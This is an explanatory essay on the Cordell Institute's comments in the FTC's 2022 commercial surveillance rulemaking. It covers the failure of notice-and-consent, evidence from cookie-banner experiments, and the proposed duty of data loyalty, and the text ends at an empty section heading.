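# The Cordell Institute's comments on the FTC's 2022 commercial surveillance rulemaking

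## What the FTC asked in 2022, and who answered for the Cordell Institute

In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, asked the public whether it should make rules on how companies collect and use personal data. Neil Richards, Woodrow Hartzog and Jordan Francis wrote the comments that the Cordell Institute at Washington University in St. Louis filed late that year. They urged the FTC to make rules and base them on a duty of data loyalty, a proposed legal duty on companies to act in the best interests of the people whose data they hold. They wanted the agency to move beyond notice and choice, which treats a data practice as acceptable if the company disclosed it and the consumer agreed or could refuse. The proceeding produced no rule, and the legal scholar María Angel wrote in *From Privacy to the Data Economy* that it appeared to be defunct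 by 2026.

In the abstract it deposited in the university's law archive, the Cordell Institute (2022) defends "commercial surveillance", the FTC's term for companies' handling of consumer data, as the correct name for what happens in the market. It argues that notice and choice has failed, and it asks the FTC to base future rules on trust, loyalty and relational vulnerability. Relational vulnerability here means the exposure of a person who must trust a company that controls what they see, what they can choose and what happens to their data.

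### Section 5 and the habit of working case by case

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Angel notes that no federal statute directly protects the data that merchants such as Amazon collect. Much of American privacy law therefore depends on this prohibition.

The FTC (2025) gives the two tests in an overview of its powers. A practice is deceptive if a company states, leaves out or does something that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what the consumer does. To establish that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

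Deception is usually the easier charge in a privacy case, because the company has put its promises in writing. Flo Health, the maker of a fertility-tracking app, promised to keep users' health data private and then shared it with analytics firms. A company that promises little, or that discloses everything in a policy few people read, is harder to charge with deception. The FTC then has to prove unfairness. Consent matters in the second part of that test, which is whether a person who clicked "agree" could reasonably have avoided the injury.

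The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, against the website GeoCities, and has brought scores of privacy and security cases since. It went after one company at a time partly because general rules were hard to make. According to *Hybrid Rulemaking Procedures of the Federal Trade Commission*, a document of the Administrative Conference of the United States, the agency did not try to write binding rules on unfair or deceptive practices until the early 1960s. It then ran 35 rulemaking proceedings under informal procedures before Congress passed the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act in 1975. That Act created Section 18 of the FTC Act, which added many procedural requirements and became the only route to a rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can generally use a simpler process where Congress has passed a statute for one sector or group, such as the Children's Online Privacy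 Protection Act.

By 2022 a majority of the commissioners thought that suing companies case by case was not enough to protect consumers. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), the notice that the Cordell Institute answered, gives several reasons. The agency generally cannot seek civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5, so a company may risk little by breaking the law once. An injunction can make a careless company secure its database, but it does not help people whose data a hacker has already stolen. Many privacy injuries are hard to value in money. The agency also lacks the staff and money to pursue every practice that journalists and researchers report. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the agency further, holding in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that it could not use its main power to sue in federal court to win money back for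 consumers. With a rule in place, the FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation if the company knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the rule forbade its conduct.

### The steps of a Section 18 rulemaking

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out the procedure. It begins with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment that the FTC issues before it proposes any rule text. The notice must briefly describe the area of inquiry, the FTC's objectives and the regulatory alternatives under consideration, and the FTC must send it to the responsible committees of the Senate and the House.

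If the FTC decides to proceed, it publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, which must state the text of the rule "with particularity" and give the reasons for it. Unlike most other agencies, the FTC may propose a rule only if it has reason to believe that the unfair or deceptive practices in question are prevalent. It can show this by citing cease-and-desist orders it has already issued against such practices or other information that indicates a widespread pattern.

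The public may then comment in writing on the text, and interested persons may present their case at an informal hearing before a presiding officer. If the commissioners find disputed material facts that need resolving, participants may submit rebuttals and, within limits, cross-examine. The presiding officer recommends a decision. If the FTC adopts a final rule, it must publish a statement covering how common the practices are, how they are unfair or deceptive, and the rule's economic effect, including on small businesses and consumers. Any interested person then has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review the rule. The court must set the rule aside if substantial evidence in the record does not support it, or if the FTC's limits on cross-examination kept out disputed facts needed for a fair decision.

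Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who had argued for a privacy rulemaking since 2019, called the process "by congressional design, laborious and time-consuming". Her colleague Alvaro Bedoya thought its bad reputation was undeserved, and pointed out that in the decade after 1975 observers had seen the Act as expanding the agency's powers. Both may be right, because Section 18 gives the FTC express authority to make rules but also gives opponents many chances to contest the facts.

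### The notice of August 2022

The 2022 document belongs to the first step. It contains questions, a survey of past cases and a general account of the data market, but no rule text. Much of the commentary did not make this clear. Richards, Hartzog and Francis, announcing their filing, said it responded to a call for comment on the FTC's "proposed rule". WashU's *New rules needed to govern consumer privacy* (2022), a university news item, used the same phrase and told readers to expect a decision in the spring. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, described the document correctly in its text but ran the headline *FTC Announces Proposed Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022). Even the Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed the notice under "Proposed Rules". Because the document contained no rule text, Richards, Hartzog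 and Francis had no clauses to support or amend and could only argue about the principles on which a later rule should rest.

The FTC announced the notice on 11 August 2022 and published it on 22 August. The vote was 3-2, with Chair Lina Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya in favour and the two Republicans, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, against.

In the notice, commercial surveillance covers gathering, combining, analysing, keeping, passing on or making money from consumer data and the information companies derive directly from it. The data include what people knowingly provide and what a company collects while they browse, and "consumer" also covers workers and businesses. In a later press release, the FTC (2022) described it more narrowly, as "the business of collecting, analyzing, and profiting from information about people". Under the notice's definition, a shop that keeps a customer's address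 to deliver a parcel is engaged in commercial surveillance. Phillips complained that the term covered any collection or use of consumer data, and he also disliked the word "surveillance".

The 95 questions fall under these headings:

| Topic | Questions | An example of what the FTC asked |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to consumers | 1–12 | Which practices are prevalent, and which harms are hard to notice or measure? |
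| Children and teenagers | 13–23 | Should teenagers have a way to erase their data? |
| Costs and benefits | 24–29 | Would a rule impede or enhance innovation and competition? |
| Rulemaking in general | 30 | Are existing law and self-regulation sufficient? |
| Data security | 31–36 | Should rules require measures such as encryption? |
| Collection, use, retention and transfer | 37–52 | Should companies collect only what the requested service needs? |
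| Automated decision-making systems | 53–64 | How prevalent is algorithmic error? |
| Discrimination | 65–72 | Can the FTC treat discrimination as an unfair practice? |
| Consumer consent | 73–82 | Should rules prohibit some practices even where consumers consent? |
| Notice, transparency and disclosure | 83–93 | Should companies have to explain how they use data to reach decisions? |
| Remedies | 94 | Should a rule name specific forms of relief? |
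| Obsolescence | 95 | How should the FTC allow for changing business models? |

In its questions on remedies, the FTC asked whether a general rule should list algorithmic disgorgement, which forbids companies from profiting from unlawful practices connected with their automated systems. It had already applied this remedy in settlements with individual companies, including the photo app Everalbum, by requiring them to delete work product derived from illegally obtained data. The FTC also asked whether there was a limit to the remedies it could create by regulation.

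The dissenters objected to the notice's breadth. Phillips wrote that it gave the public no idea which rules might follow, and that commenters could not supply useful figures on costs and benefits without a defined practice to measure. He would have supported a rule on data security, on which the agency had brought around 80 cases and the notice asked six questions. He also disputed the majority's evidence that the practices at issue were prevalent. The past actions it cited involved very different conduct, from a "revenge porn" site to inaccurate tenant screening, and the FTC had never alleged that targeted advertising was unfair in itself. Wilson feared above all that opponents of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill then before the House, would use the proceeding as an excuse to stop it. Bedoya replied that at such an early stage "breadth is a feature, not a bug".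 That is a fair defence of a request for information, but it does not answer Phillips's point about prevalence, which the FTC would have had to address before proposing any rule.

On 8 September 2022 the FTC held an online public forum with a panel of industry representatives, a panel of consumer advocates, and time for members of the public to speak. According to the FTC's transcript, *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking* (2022), Khan opened the forum by explaining that the agency wanted to find out whether unlawful data practices had become so prevalent that the market needed general rules. An FTC lawyer singled out three questions for commenters: which practices are prevalent, how the FTC should identify and evaluate harm, and which harms its past cases had missed. She asked for empirical data where people had it.

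The members of the industry panel did not all agree. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, cited research by the economist Alessandro Acquisti showing that behavioural advertising raised publishers' revenue by only three percent, and said that most of the benefit went to the dominant platforms. Marshall Erwin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wanted regulators to impose costs on bad actors because technical protections would not be enough.

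### The Institute, the authors and the date

The Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine and Law is part of Washington University in St. Louis. Richards, the Koch Distinguished Professor in Law there, is its co-director. Hartzog is a professor of law at Boston University and a fellow of the Institute, and Francis was a research fellow when the three wrote the filing. According to the Institute, the filing took months to draft. Richards and Hartzog had by then worked on data loyalty for years. Microsoft's July 2022 notice, *Professors Hartzog and Richards Advocate for Data Loyalty in Privacy Legislation*, quotes their definition that organizations we trust should not process data or design tools "in ways that conflict with our best interests". Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023) returned to the subject in a law journal article, *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*. Hartzog also testified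 about artificial intelligence to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Hartzog, Richards and Durrie (2023) then discussed how to stop developers of large language models from exploiting users' data in their written answers, *Senator Josh Hawley Questions for the Record*.

The Cordell Institute's comment dates from late November 2022, but the exact day of filing is uncertain. Comments were originally due on 21 October. Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for 60 more days, according to MediaPost's *FTC Extends Deadline To Weigh In On Commercial Surveillance*. The FTC gave them 31, by a vote of four to none with Wilson abstaining, and its extension notice, also titled *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), set the new deadline at 21 November. Other organizations' comments are dated that day, including *Comments of the International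 Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Gilman and Stout, 2022) and *Comments of Consumer Reports* (Brookman, Sharma and Sampath, 2022). The Cordell Institute's own citation gives 29 November, eight days after the deadline. This may be the day the comment appeared online, since the FTC posted comments to the public docket after receiving them, but neither the Institute's announcement nor its citation makes this clear.

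The FTC's notice states that most people do not understand the market for their data, and its footnote cites *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, a 2019 article by Richards and Hartzog. Khan's accompanying statement quotes Richards's book *Why Privacy Matters* on the scale of surveillance and cites an article by Hartzog and the privacy scholar Daniel Solove on the FTC's case law. It also draws on another article by Hartzog and Richards for the view that procedural protections sidestep the question of whether companies should collect certain data at all. The majority had therefore taken some of its doubts about consent from Richards and Hartzog, who then endorsed those doubts in their filing, so the notice and the filing are not two independent findings on that point.

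## The case against relying on consumer consent

This account of the filing is based on its authors' abstract and public statements. Their first two arguments concern the name "commercial surveillance" and the failure of notice and choice.

### The dispute over the word "surveillance"

The Cordell Institute defends the term "commercial surveillance" on the grounds that companies track people online, identify them, classify them and turn them into commodities. It says this causes substantial injury. Consumers feel betrayed when a company uses their data in ways that do not help them, and they lose trust in digital markets. The Institute also sees risks to mental health, civil rights and democracy. It argues that the benefits go disproportionately to industry and so do not outweigh these harms.

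This reasoning follows the FTC's unfairness test, but its treatment of benefits is weak. Whether companies gain more than consumers is irrelevant under the test, and a practice can enrich a company and still help its customers. In *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI*, a speech she gave as a Republican FTC commissioner, Melissa Holyoak (2024) listed some of these benefits. Many people seem to enjoy free websites that targeted advertising pays for, relevant advertisements save shoppers some searching, and small firms can find customers more easily. She cited research in which most people preferred tracking to paying for content, though she noted that the researchers had not offered them advertising matched to the page instead of the person. The balance of harms and benefits probably differs between practices, which is a problem for any argument about commercial surveillance as a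 whole.

The term "commercial surveillance" drew complaints from the start. In his dissent, which Angel quotes, Commissioner Phillips called it an "academic pejorative" that likened ordinary companies to COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert programme against political and civil rights groups. Holyoak thought the term might be merely silly, but feared it suggested that the FTC had prejudged difficult questions. She said it also made it easier to confuse lawful targeted advertising with unlawful conduct such as Flo Health's. In a July 2024 statement, she preferred the neutral terms "privacy" and "data practices".

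In the Washington Examiner's *The Federal Trade Commission’s misbegotten look at ‘commercial surveillance’*, a writer who had filed a comment with Neil Chilson argued that surveillance implies a watcher who dominates the person watched, whereas customers can take their money elsewhere. But customers can leave only in response to practices they know about, and Holyoak herself said consumers probably have little or no understanding of how much data companies collect and sell. The Institute's view that the relationship is unequal is closer to the facts on this point.

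The label "commercial surveillance" has almost no legal effect, however, because whether a practice is unfair or deceptive does not depend on whether it counts as surveillance. The label also does not help the FTC show prevalence because, as Holyoak pointed out, the unfair or deceptive practices themselves must be common. Commercial surveillance as the agency defines it is obviously prevalent, but that does not show that unlawful conduct is. The Institute asks the FTC to regulate only disloyal commercial surveillance, which concedes much of the critics' point that the category is too broad.

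The word had more effect on the policy agenda. Angel studied 112 FTC documents from 2018 to 2025 and concluded that the agency chose the word deliberately, to shift attention from individual privacy harms and consent to the power of companies in the data economy. If she is right, the critics were correct that the word was not neutral. But a rule would still have had to identify specific practices and the injuries they cause.

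### Why a click is poor evidence of a choice

In WashU's news item, Richards called consumers' choice and consent "illusory". In its abstract, the Institute attributes this to cognitive and structural problems that prevent people from managing their own privacy. The cognitive problems are that most people do not read privacy policies, many who try do not understand them, and it is hard to imagine what might go wrong years after handing over an email address.

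Even a careful reader of privacy notices could not overcome the structural problems that Solove (2013) described in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*. Too many organizations collect personal data for anyone to deal with each separately, and people cannot weigh the costs and benefits of a disclosure without knowing how others may later use it. Solove also argued that these costs and benefits should be assessed cumulatively. A purchase, a location and a search may each reveal little, but a company that combines them can infer that someone is pregnant.

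The Institute says that notice and choice "manufactures consent". A company can satisfy the system by publishing a policy and recording that the customer clicked or kept using the service. It can collect millions of these records without any customer having considered the terms. The records then help the company defend itself against charges of deception or unfairness. This helps explain the Institute's complaint that notice and choice has legitimized harmful practices as well as failing to stop them.

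The abstract mentions "pathologies" that undermine consent but does not list them. *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, a 2019 article by Richards and Hartzog, names three: unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent. A person may not know what they are agreeing to, may have no acceptable way to refuse, or may lack the capacity to agree. The article's standard for consent is "knowing and voluntary" agreement, ideally between parties with equal bargaining power. As Richards and Hartzog describe American law, a notice buried in a dense policy can be enough, even when the only choice is to accept the terms or go without the service.

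The article also sets out when consent is most valid:

- People face the choice infrequently.
- They can easily and vividly imagine the harm that might result.
- They have good reason to choose consciously and seriously.

A patient deciding whether to have an operation usually meets all three conditions, while someone closing a pop-up to read a recipe meets none. Richards and Hartzog do not want to abolish consent. The Institute likewise accepts in its filing that consent can work in some situations, but says digital markets rarely provide them. Sivan-Sevilla, Nissenbaum and Parham (2022) went further in *Public Comment for FTC's Commercial Surveillance ANPR*, arguing that notice and consent may itself be an unfair and deceptive practice.

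Richards and Hartzog used their account to answer the "privacy paradox", a familiar objection that people may not value privacy much because they say they value it and then give it away. They replied that companies can nudge and manipulate people against their own interests, so behaviour under those conditions does not show what people want. This reply depends on how strongly design affects behaviour, which researchers can measure.

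### How a consent screen steers people

Manipulative design, also called dark patterns, is interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. On consent screens, designers often make refusing harder, such as by putting it behind extra clicks. They can also make one button brighter or place it first, or describe data sharing in flattering language.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, tested a typical cookie banner. Cookies are small files that websites store in a browser, and advertisers can use them to follow a person from site to site. The banner has two buttons, "accept all" and "cookie settings", and an X in the corner. Accepting takes one click. To refuse, a visitor must open the settings, which list six categories of cookie, and reject them there. Most American websites treat closing the banner with the X as acceptance, but 52.2 percent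 of the participants wrongly believed that it meant rejection. The version in the experiment was mild because every category on the settings page started switched off. A company that wanted more data could start with them all switched on.

The researchers recruited American adults online and had them install a browser extension that replaced websites' consent banners with one of six designs chosen at random. Where it could, the extension also passed people's choices on to the websites, so the choices had real consequences. The 563 participants in the final sample visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The table shows the results for a neutral banner, which displayed every option, and how many percentage points they changed when the researchers altered the banner.

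| Banner | Accept all, assigned sites | Reject all, assigned sites | Accept all, usual browsing | Reject all, usual browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65% | 24% | 61% | 14% |
| "Reject all" behind settings | +8.3 | −17.8 | +5.4 | −9.4 |
| "Accept all" behind settings | −46.4 | +19.3 | −42.7 | +8.6 |
| "Accept all" at the top | +2.0 | −0.7 | +3.8 | −0.1 |

Hiding the option to refuse cut rejections by about three quarters on the assigned sites and two thirds in ordinary browsing. Rearranging the buttons had much smaller effects, several of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Institute treats the spread of manipulative design as further evidence that notice and choice has failed, and these results support its case. The company that wants consent also designs the consent screen, so a high acceptance rate may reflect the design as much as users' wishes.

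The same experiment counts against the claim that choice is wholly illusory. Most participants accepted cookies even on the neutral banner. After adjusting for people who misunderstood the X, Farronato and colleagues estimated that 62 or 63 percent wanted to accept and 30 percent wanted to reject. Participants' survey answers suggested that they broadly understood what cookies do. They were willing to install research software in their browsers for $7.50, so they may care less about privacy than most people. They may also have wanted working websites more than targeted advertising. Of those who chose individual categories, 83 percent allowed cookies for preferences and functionality, but only 7 percent allowed advertising cookies. Even so, the estimates suggest that obstruction mainly harms a large minority who would otherwise refuse.

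Banners on real websites can be worse than the experimental ones. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, built a program that reads a banner, presses its buttons and records which cookies the site sets at each stage. They ran it on 14,000 websites in the European Union, the United States and the global top rankings. Sites often set cookies before visitors had chosen or after they had refused, and often made it hard to withdraw consent. Those that made withdrawal hard set 25 percent more cookies on average. One German site asked visitors for €4 to opt out and warned that 207 other companies might otherwise profile them. Some of what the program detects is not clearly manipulation, such as the lack of a plain definition of cookies, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge the law does not always require.

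Some sites ignore a visitor's refusal. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites an earlier study of 97,000 European websites, in which 65.4 percent of those offering a reject option placed analytics or advertising cookies after the visitor had used it. European law already requires consent to be freely given, informed and unambiguous, a stricter standard than the American one, so tightening the legal definition has not been enough to prevent this. A defender of consent could fairly reply that the problem is weak enforcement, and that regulators should punish companies for disregarding a refusal.

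### Whether consent can be repaired

The law professor Mark Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves". Holyoak's speech contains the best official defence of notice and consent, partly because she concedes so much. She agreed that the FTC had relied too heavily on "the fiction of informed consent" and doubted that she had ever read a privacy policy in full. But she argued that people want different amounts of privacy, so a uniform rule would deprive some of them of a bargain they would happily make. She therefore wanted better default settings, fewer and more thoughtful notices, more competition on privacy and some firm protections where appropriate. She also pointed out that the FTC's recent privacy orders, which the agency had advertised as bans, still allowed some data practices with consent.

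Holyoak doubted that the usual alternatives to consent would work much better. If a law let companies collect only the data their service needs, a fashion blog could collect none. But its owner could redefine the service as a free blog supported by targeted advertising, which needs a great deal of data. Solove described a related problem in 2013, which he called the consent dilemma. He argued that consent is often not meaningful, but that paternalistic rules deny people the freedom to choose even more directly.

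One serious proposal for making consent more meaningful, from Frischmann and Rajtmajer's *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (2026), would require a company to produce reliable evidence that a person understood the important terms before the agreement could take effect. They say this is affordable because companies already test comprehension in online ethics training. The requirement would deal directly with unwitting consent, but it would do less for a person who understands the terms and has no acceptable alternative. Nor could anyone pass a comprehension test at every website they visit. Frischmann and Rajtmajer therefore identify five contexts in which the case for their standard is strong.

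A single privacy setting in the browser would reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Participants in the banner experiment visited about 53 different sites a week and spent 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner in ordinary browsing. If every site had a banner, responding to them would take over six minutes a week, time the researchers valued at $4. Corren, a legal scholar, argues that regulators should consider this burden on individuals as they consider the burden of regulation on firms. In their May 2026 summary, Farronato and colleagues estimate that browser-level controls improve consumers' welfare 150 percent more than a ban on manipulative banners. This estimate is consistent with what Richards and Hartzog wrote about infrequent choices. It also suggests that the conditions for valid consent are less rare than the Institute implies, provided that the law changes where and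 how often companies ask.

But people cannot learn from a browser setting what a company will do with their data years later, and the experiment's welfare estimates leave out the effect of one person's choice on others. In *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis (2026) disputes the assumption that a decision to share data mainly concerns the person sharing it. He also denies that better decision-makers would produce the right level of privacy. This is the hardest objection for defenders of consent to answer. A user who uploads an address book may have read every term and be happy with the exchange, but the friends whose numbers are in it have not agreed to anything. A limit on what the company may do with the numbers could protect them in a way that better notices would not.

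## Loyalty as the test of an unfair data practice

To limit what companies do with data regardless of what their customers have agreed to, the FTC needs a standard for deciding which uses to forbid. The Cordell Institute proposes loyalty as that standard in its third argument.

### From dependence to unfairness

The Cordell Institute bases its argument on what it calls relational vulnerability. People give technology companies their data out of necessity and depend on them not to misuse it, while those companies shape what people see and choose. The relationship matters because it is ongoing. A shop that sells someone a bad kettle harms them once, but a social network deals with the same person every day, learns more about them each time, and can rearrange the options it shows them.

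The Institute argues that the law does little to stop companies from using their position to benefit themselves. It calls this self-serving conduct disloyal, and says the market encourages it by rewarding companies that extract ever more data and attention for short-term profit. It also argues that disloyal commercial surveillance meets every part of the FTC's unfairness test.

| Part of the test | The Institute's argument | What the FTC would still need to show |
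|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury | Disloyal practices leave consumers substantially worse off | What a particular practice costs people |
| Not reasonably avoidable | Consumers are too vulnerable to protect themselves | That users could not detect the practice or easily leave |
| Not outweighed by benefits | Disloyalty cancels any benefit by "poisoning the marketplace" | That the damage to trust is real and exceeds the benefits |

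The argument is most convincing on the second part. The failures of consent described above suggest that people often cannot avoid an injury, and dependence on a company makes avoiding it harder. But dependence varies, since a recipe website is much easier to leave than the only app that a child's school uses.

The Institute claims that all disloyal surveillance causes substantial privacy injuries, though not all privacy injuries come from disloyal surveillance. The qualification is sensible, since a company can carelessly lose data to hackers without betraying anyone. The main claim is too strong. A shop that ticks the newsletter box in advance puts its own interests first, but the customer may lose only the few seconds it takes to delete an email.

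The claim about benefits has a similar problem. The Institute argues that people share data and spend money when they trust companies, and that markets break down without that trust. This may be true, but the FTC would need evidence that people behave this way. The agency's notice cites research suggesting that consumers have become resigned to data collection. Resigned consumers may keep using services they distrust, in which case the market is unpleasant for them but has not broken down.

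The Institute says that disloyalty negates "any possible" offsetting benefit, which comes close to settling the matter by definition. If a practice counts as disloyal only when it does more harm than good, the claim is true, but the FTC must weigh harms and benefits before it can call anything disloyal. If disloyalty only means that a company put itself first, some disloyal practices will have benefits. A supermarket might use purchase records to send coupons that steer customers towards its most profitable brands but still save them money. The Institute gives good reason to suspect such practices, but it does not show that they automatically meet the third part of the test.

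A loyalty test helps narrow the inquiry. The Institute says loyalty separates harmful surveillance from "market intelligence that can benefit everyone", so the FTC could write precise rules against the worst practices. This partly answers Phillips's complaint that the FTC had not identified the conduct it wanted to regulate, but the rules would be only as precise as the definition of loyalty.

### An illustration: the app that delays a reminder

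In an invented example, a free video app records when each user pauses, skips or stops watching. One user has set it to remind her to stop at 11 p.m. The company's software predicts that she will watch for another 40 minutes if it delays the reminder and plays a clip about an unsolved crime. The company earns money from advertisements, so it lets the software do this most nights.

Her injury is lost time and sleep, which are hard to value. The FTC can treat a small harm to many people as substantial, so a practice affecting millions of users could qualify. The agency would want evidence of the effect, and the company may already have some if it tested the delay on some users and not others.

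She could not see that the app had delayed the reminder, and she had already taken a reasonable step to protect herself, which the company defeated with data about her own habits. These facts answer the objection the company will raise, that she could have avoided the injury by deleting the app.

She gets a free app and clips she enjoys, but a rule would forbid only the delayed reminder, so the FTC should compare the app with a version whose reminder works. The benefits of the delay are small: some advertising revenue, which may help to keep the app free, and 40 minutes of clips that she had decided not to watch. The practice looks unfair even without any claim about a poisoned marketplace. It is probably also deceptive, because the company offered a reminder and withheld it. This fits the Institute's view that disloyalty can reveal both unfairness and deception.

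The case is much harder to judge without the reminder. A user who watches until midnight may be acting against her own interests, or she may just like the clips. Her viewing records can't show which, because the company influenced the behaviour they record. To apply the loyalty test, the FTC would still have to determine what is in the user's interest, and it would need other evidence, such as surveys or signs that users had tried to cut down.

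The company could also pool the same records to find out which subtitles viewers cannot read. This would help both the company and its viewers, and it is presumably what the Institute means by market intelligence.

### How Richards and Hartzog define the duty

The details of the duty come from Richards and Hartzog's earlier academic articles, not from the filing. In 2020, they proposed a "no conflict" rule to reduce self-dealing by technology companies, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2020). *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) sets out the fuller version, in which a company's duty extends as far as people have exposed their data and online experiences to it. On this approach, a weather app that has only their postcode would owe its users less than a phone maker that knows where they sleep.

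In the article, Richards and Hartzog also argue that loyalty should mean a commitment to people's best interests rather than obedience. Obedience would bring back the problem of consent, because a company could treat every click as an instruction. But a best-interests standard sometimes requires a company, regulator or court to decide what is good for people who disagree with one another, which is the paternalism Solove warned about. Richards and Hartzog suggest using the duty to create rebuttable presumptions, so that certain practices would count as disloyal unless the company proved otherwise. This would fit the Institute's claim about benefits better than its categorical wording does, but under Section 5 the FTC would have to justify such a presumption with evidence.

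Critics have called duties of data loyalty vague, unworkable, unnecessary and too focused on individuals. Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, responded by proposing specific rules, alongside the general duty, for five contexts:

- collection, or what data a company takes
- personalization, or how it treats people differently on the basis of their data
- gatekeeping, or whom it allows to reach people and their data
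- influencing, or how it steers their choices
- mediation, or how it arranges their dealings with one another

*Legislating Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) calls the fourth context "persuasion" but uses the same structure. The structure matters for the FTC because a Section 18 rule must define particular unfair or deceptive practices. A rule against delaying a reminder that the user had requested could meet that requirement, but a rule that merely told companies to serve their users' best interests probably would not.

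The criticism that the duty of loyalty was vague had some merit. In an article proposing a concrete model a year after the filing, Richards and colleagues acknowledged that it was still somewhat uncertain what the duty should require. They based the model on existing rules and bipartisan bills to show that it was feasible, and hoped that loyalty could become the foundation of American privacy law, as fundamental rights are in the European Union.

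The objection that a duty of loyalty is individualistic is harder to answer. A duty to people who trust a company does not obviously protect the friends listed in a user's uploaded address book, who may have no relationship with the company.

### Automated decisions about credit, housing and work

The FTC asked how common algorithmic error was, whether it was inevitable, and whether companies trusted automated decision-making systems too much. It also asked about the costs and benefits of using these systems for housing, credit and employment, whether companies should have to certify that their systems met standards of accuracy and reliability, and who should set those standards. Its questions about discrimination included how to measure it and whether the FTC should restrict systems that produce discriminatory results. According to *FTC Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Commercial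 Surveillance*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agency also asked whether rules could better protect communities that do not speak English from fraud and abuse.

The Institute's abstract makes no separate proposal on automated systems, so readers can only infer from its general argument how a loyalty rule would apply to them. The rule would probably help with some of these problems much more than others.

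A loyalty test would help most where a company tunes a system to profit from people's weaknesses. A loan comparison site might rank offers by the commission it earns while telling borrowers it has found them the best deal. An insurer might use data to identify customers who are unlikely to shop around and charge them more. The FTC's notice cites a report by the news organization The Markup on an Allstate car-insurance algorithm that, according to the headline, "squeezes big spenders". In these cases the system can work as its owner intended, so testing it for accuracy would miss the problem.

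The loyalty test is less useful for honest mistakes. A bank whose software wrongly rejects good borrowers harms applicants but also loses business, so it has no selfish reason to keep the error. Standards of care and accuracy, such as the certification the FTC asked about, fit this case better.

Discrimination is even harder to judge by a test of loyalty. A company whose system serves most users well but consistently fails a minority could still claim to be loyal to its users in general. The person affected may also never have chosen the company. A tenant has little control over which screening service a landlord uses, and the service works for the landlord. The tenant is vulnerable, but it is less clear that they have entrusted anything to the service. Loyalty also cannot mean that every applicant gets the loan or the flat, since lenders and landlords have legitimate reasons to refuse some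 people. Preventing discrimination would still depend mostly on rules against it.

### Duties to users and duties to shareholders

The best-known criticism of data loyalty is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019). Khan was chairing the FTC when the Institute's comments arrived. The paper criticizes a related proposal by the law professor Jack Balkin. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, and Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users special duties, as doctors and lawyers do to patients and clients.

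Khan and Pozen made two objections that also bear on the Institute's argument. The first is that directors owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders under company law, and they cannot be fully loyal to both shareholders and users if the company makes its money by exploiting users' data. Tamara Piety, a law professor who supported the critique, wrote in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries* that advocates of the model had been "a bit fuzzy" about how to reconcile the two loyalties. The second objection is that duties to users would leave in place the underlying problems of the platforms' large market shares and surveillance-based business models. They feared that lawmakers would then become complacent and give up on stronger public regulation.

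*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2021) discusses the conflict with shareholders and the related objection that large technology companies are too self-interested to be loyal in practice. The conflict with shareholders has a fairly simple answer if the duty comes from a statute or regulation. Directors must pursue profit within the law, and a shareholder cannot demand the profits of an illegal practice. For example, a drug company has to test its medicines even when testing is expensive. The conflict returns when the duty is vague, because directors can then choose the most profitable reading. This is another reason to prefer specific rules to a general command.

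*Corporate Law’s Duty of Data Loyalty*, Richards and Hartzog's latest work on the subject, written with Andy Serwin and Ryan Durrie, argues that Delaware law already requires directors to look after a company's data practices. Data have become indispensable to most businesses, so the existing duties of care, loyalty and oversight must cover whether the company obtained its data legally and can go on using them. On this view, directors must comply with current law and prepare for foreseeable changes to it.

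That weakens the idea that handling data carefully benefits users at shareholders' expense. But it does not fully answer Khan and Pozen because, as Serwin and colleagues point out, directors owe this duty to the corporation, not to the people whose data it holds. Directors could fulfil it by managing legal risk well while the company continued to exploit its users lawfully.

The objection about business models depends on how strict the duty is. In 2021, Richards and Hartzog tried to answer criticisms including that loyalty would entrench surveillance capitalism and that it would end targeted advertising. A single version of the duty could hardly do both. A weak version might curb the worst practices and leave the rest of the market alone, while a strict one could make much of current advertising illegal.

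Khan and Pozen's fear of complacency applies less to the Institute's filing than to Balkin's model, since the Institute was asking a public regulator to make binding rules and to use loyalty to decide which practices to target. Khan and Pozen's point about market power still applies, because a dominant platform could treat its users loyally and remain dominant.

### Loyalty duties in later bills

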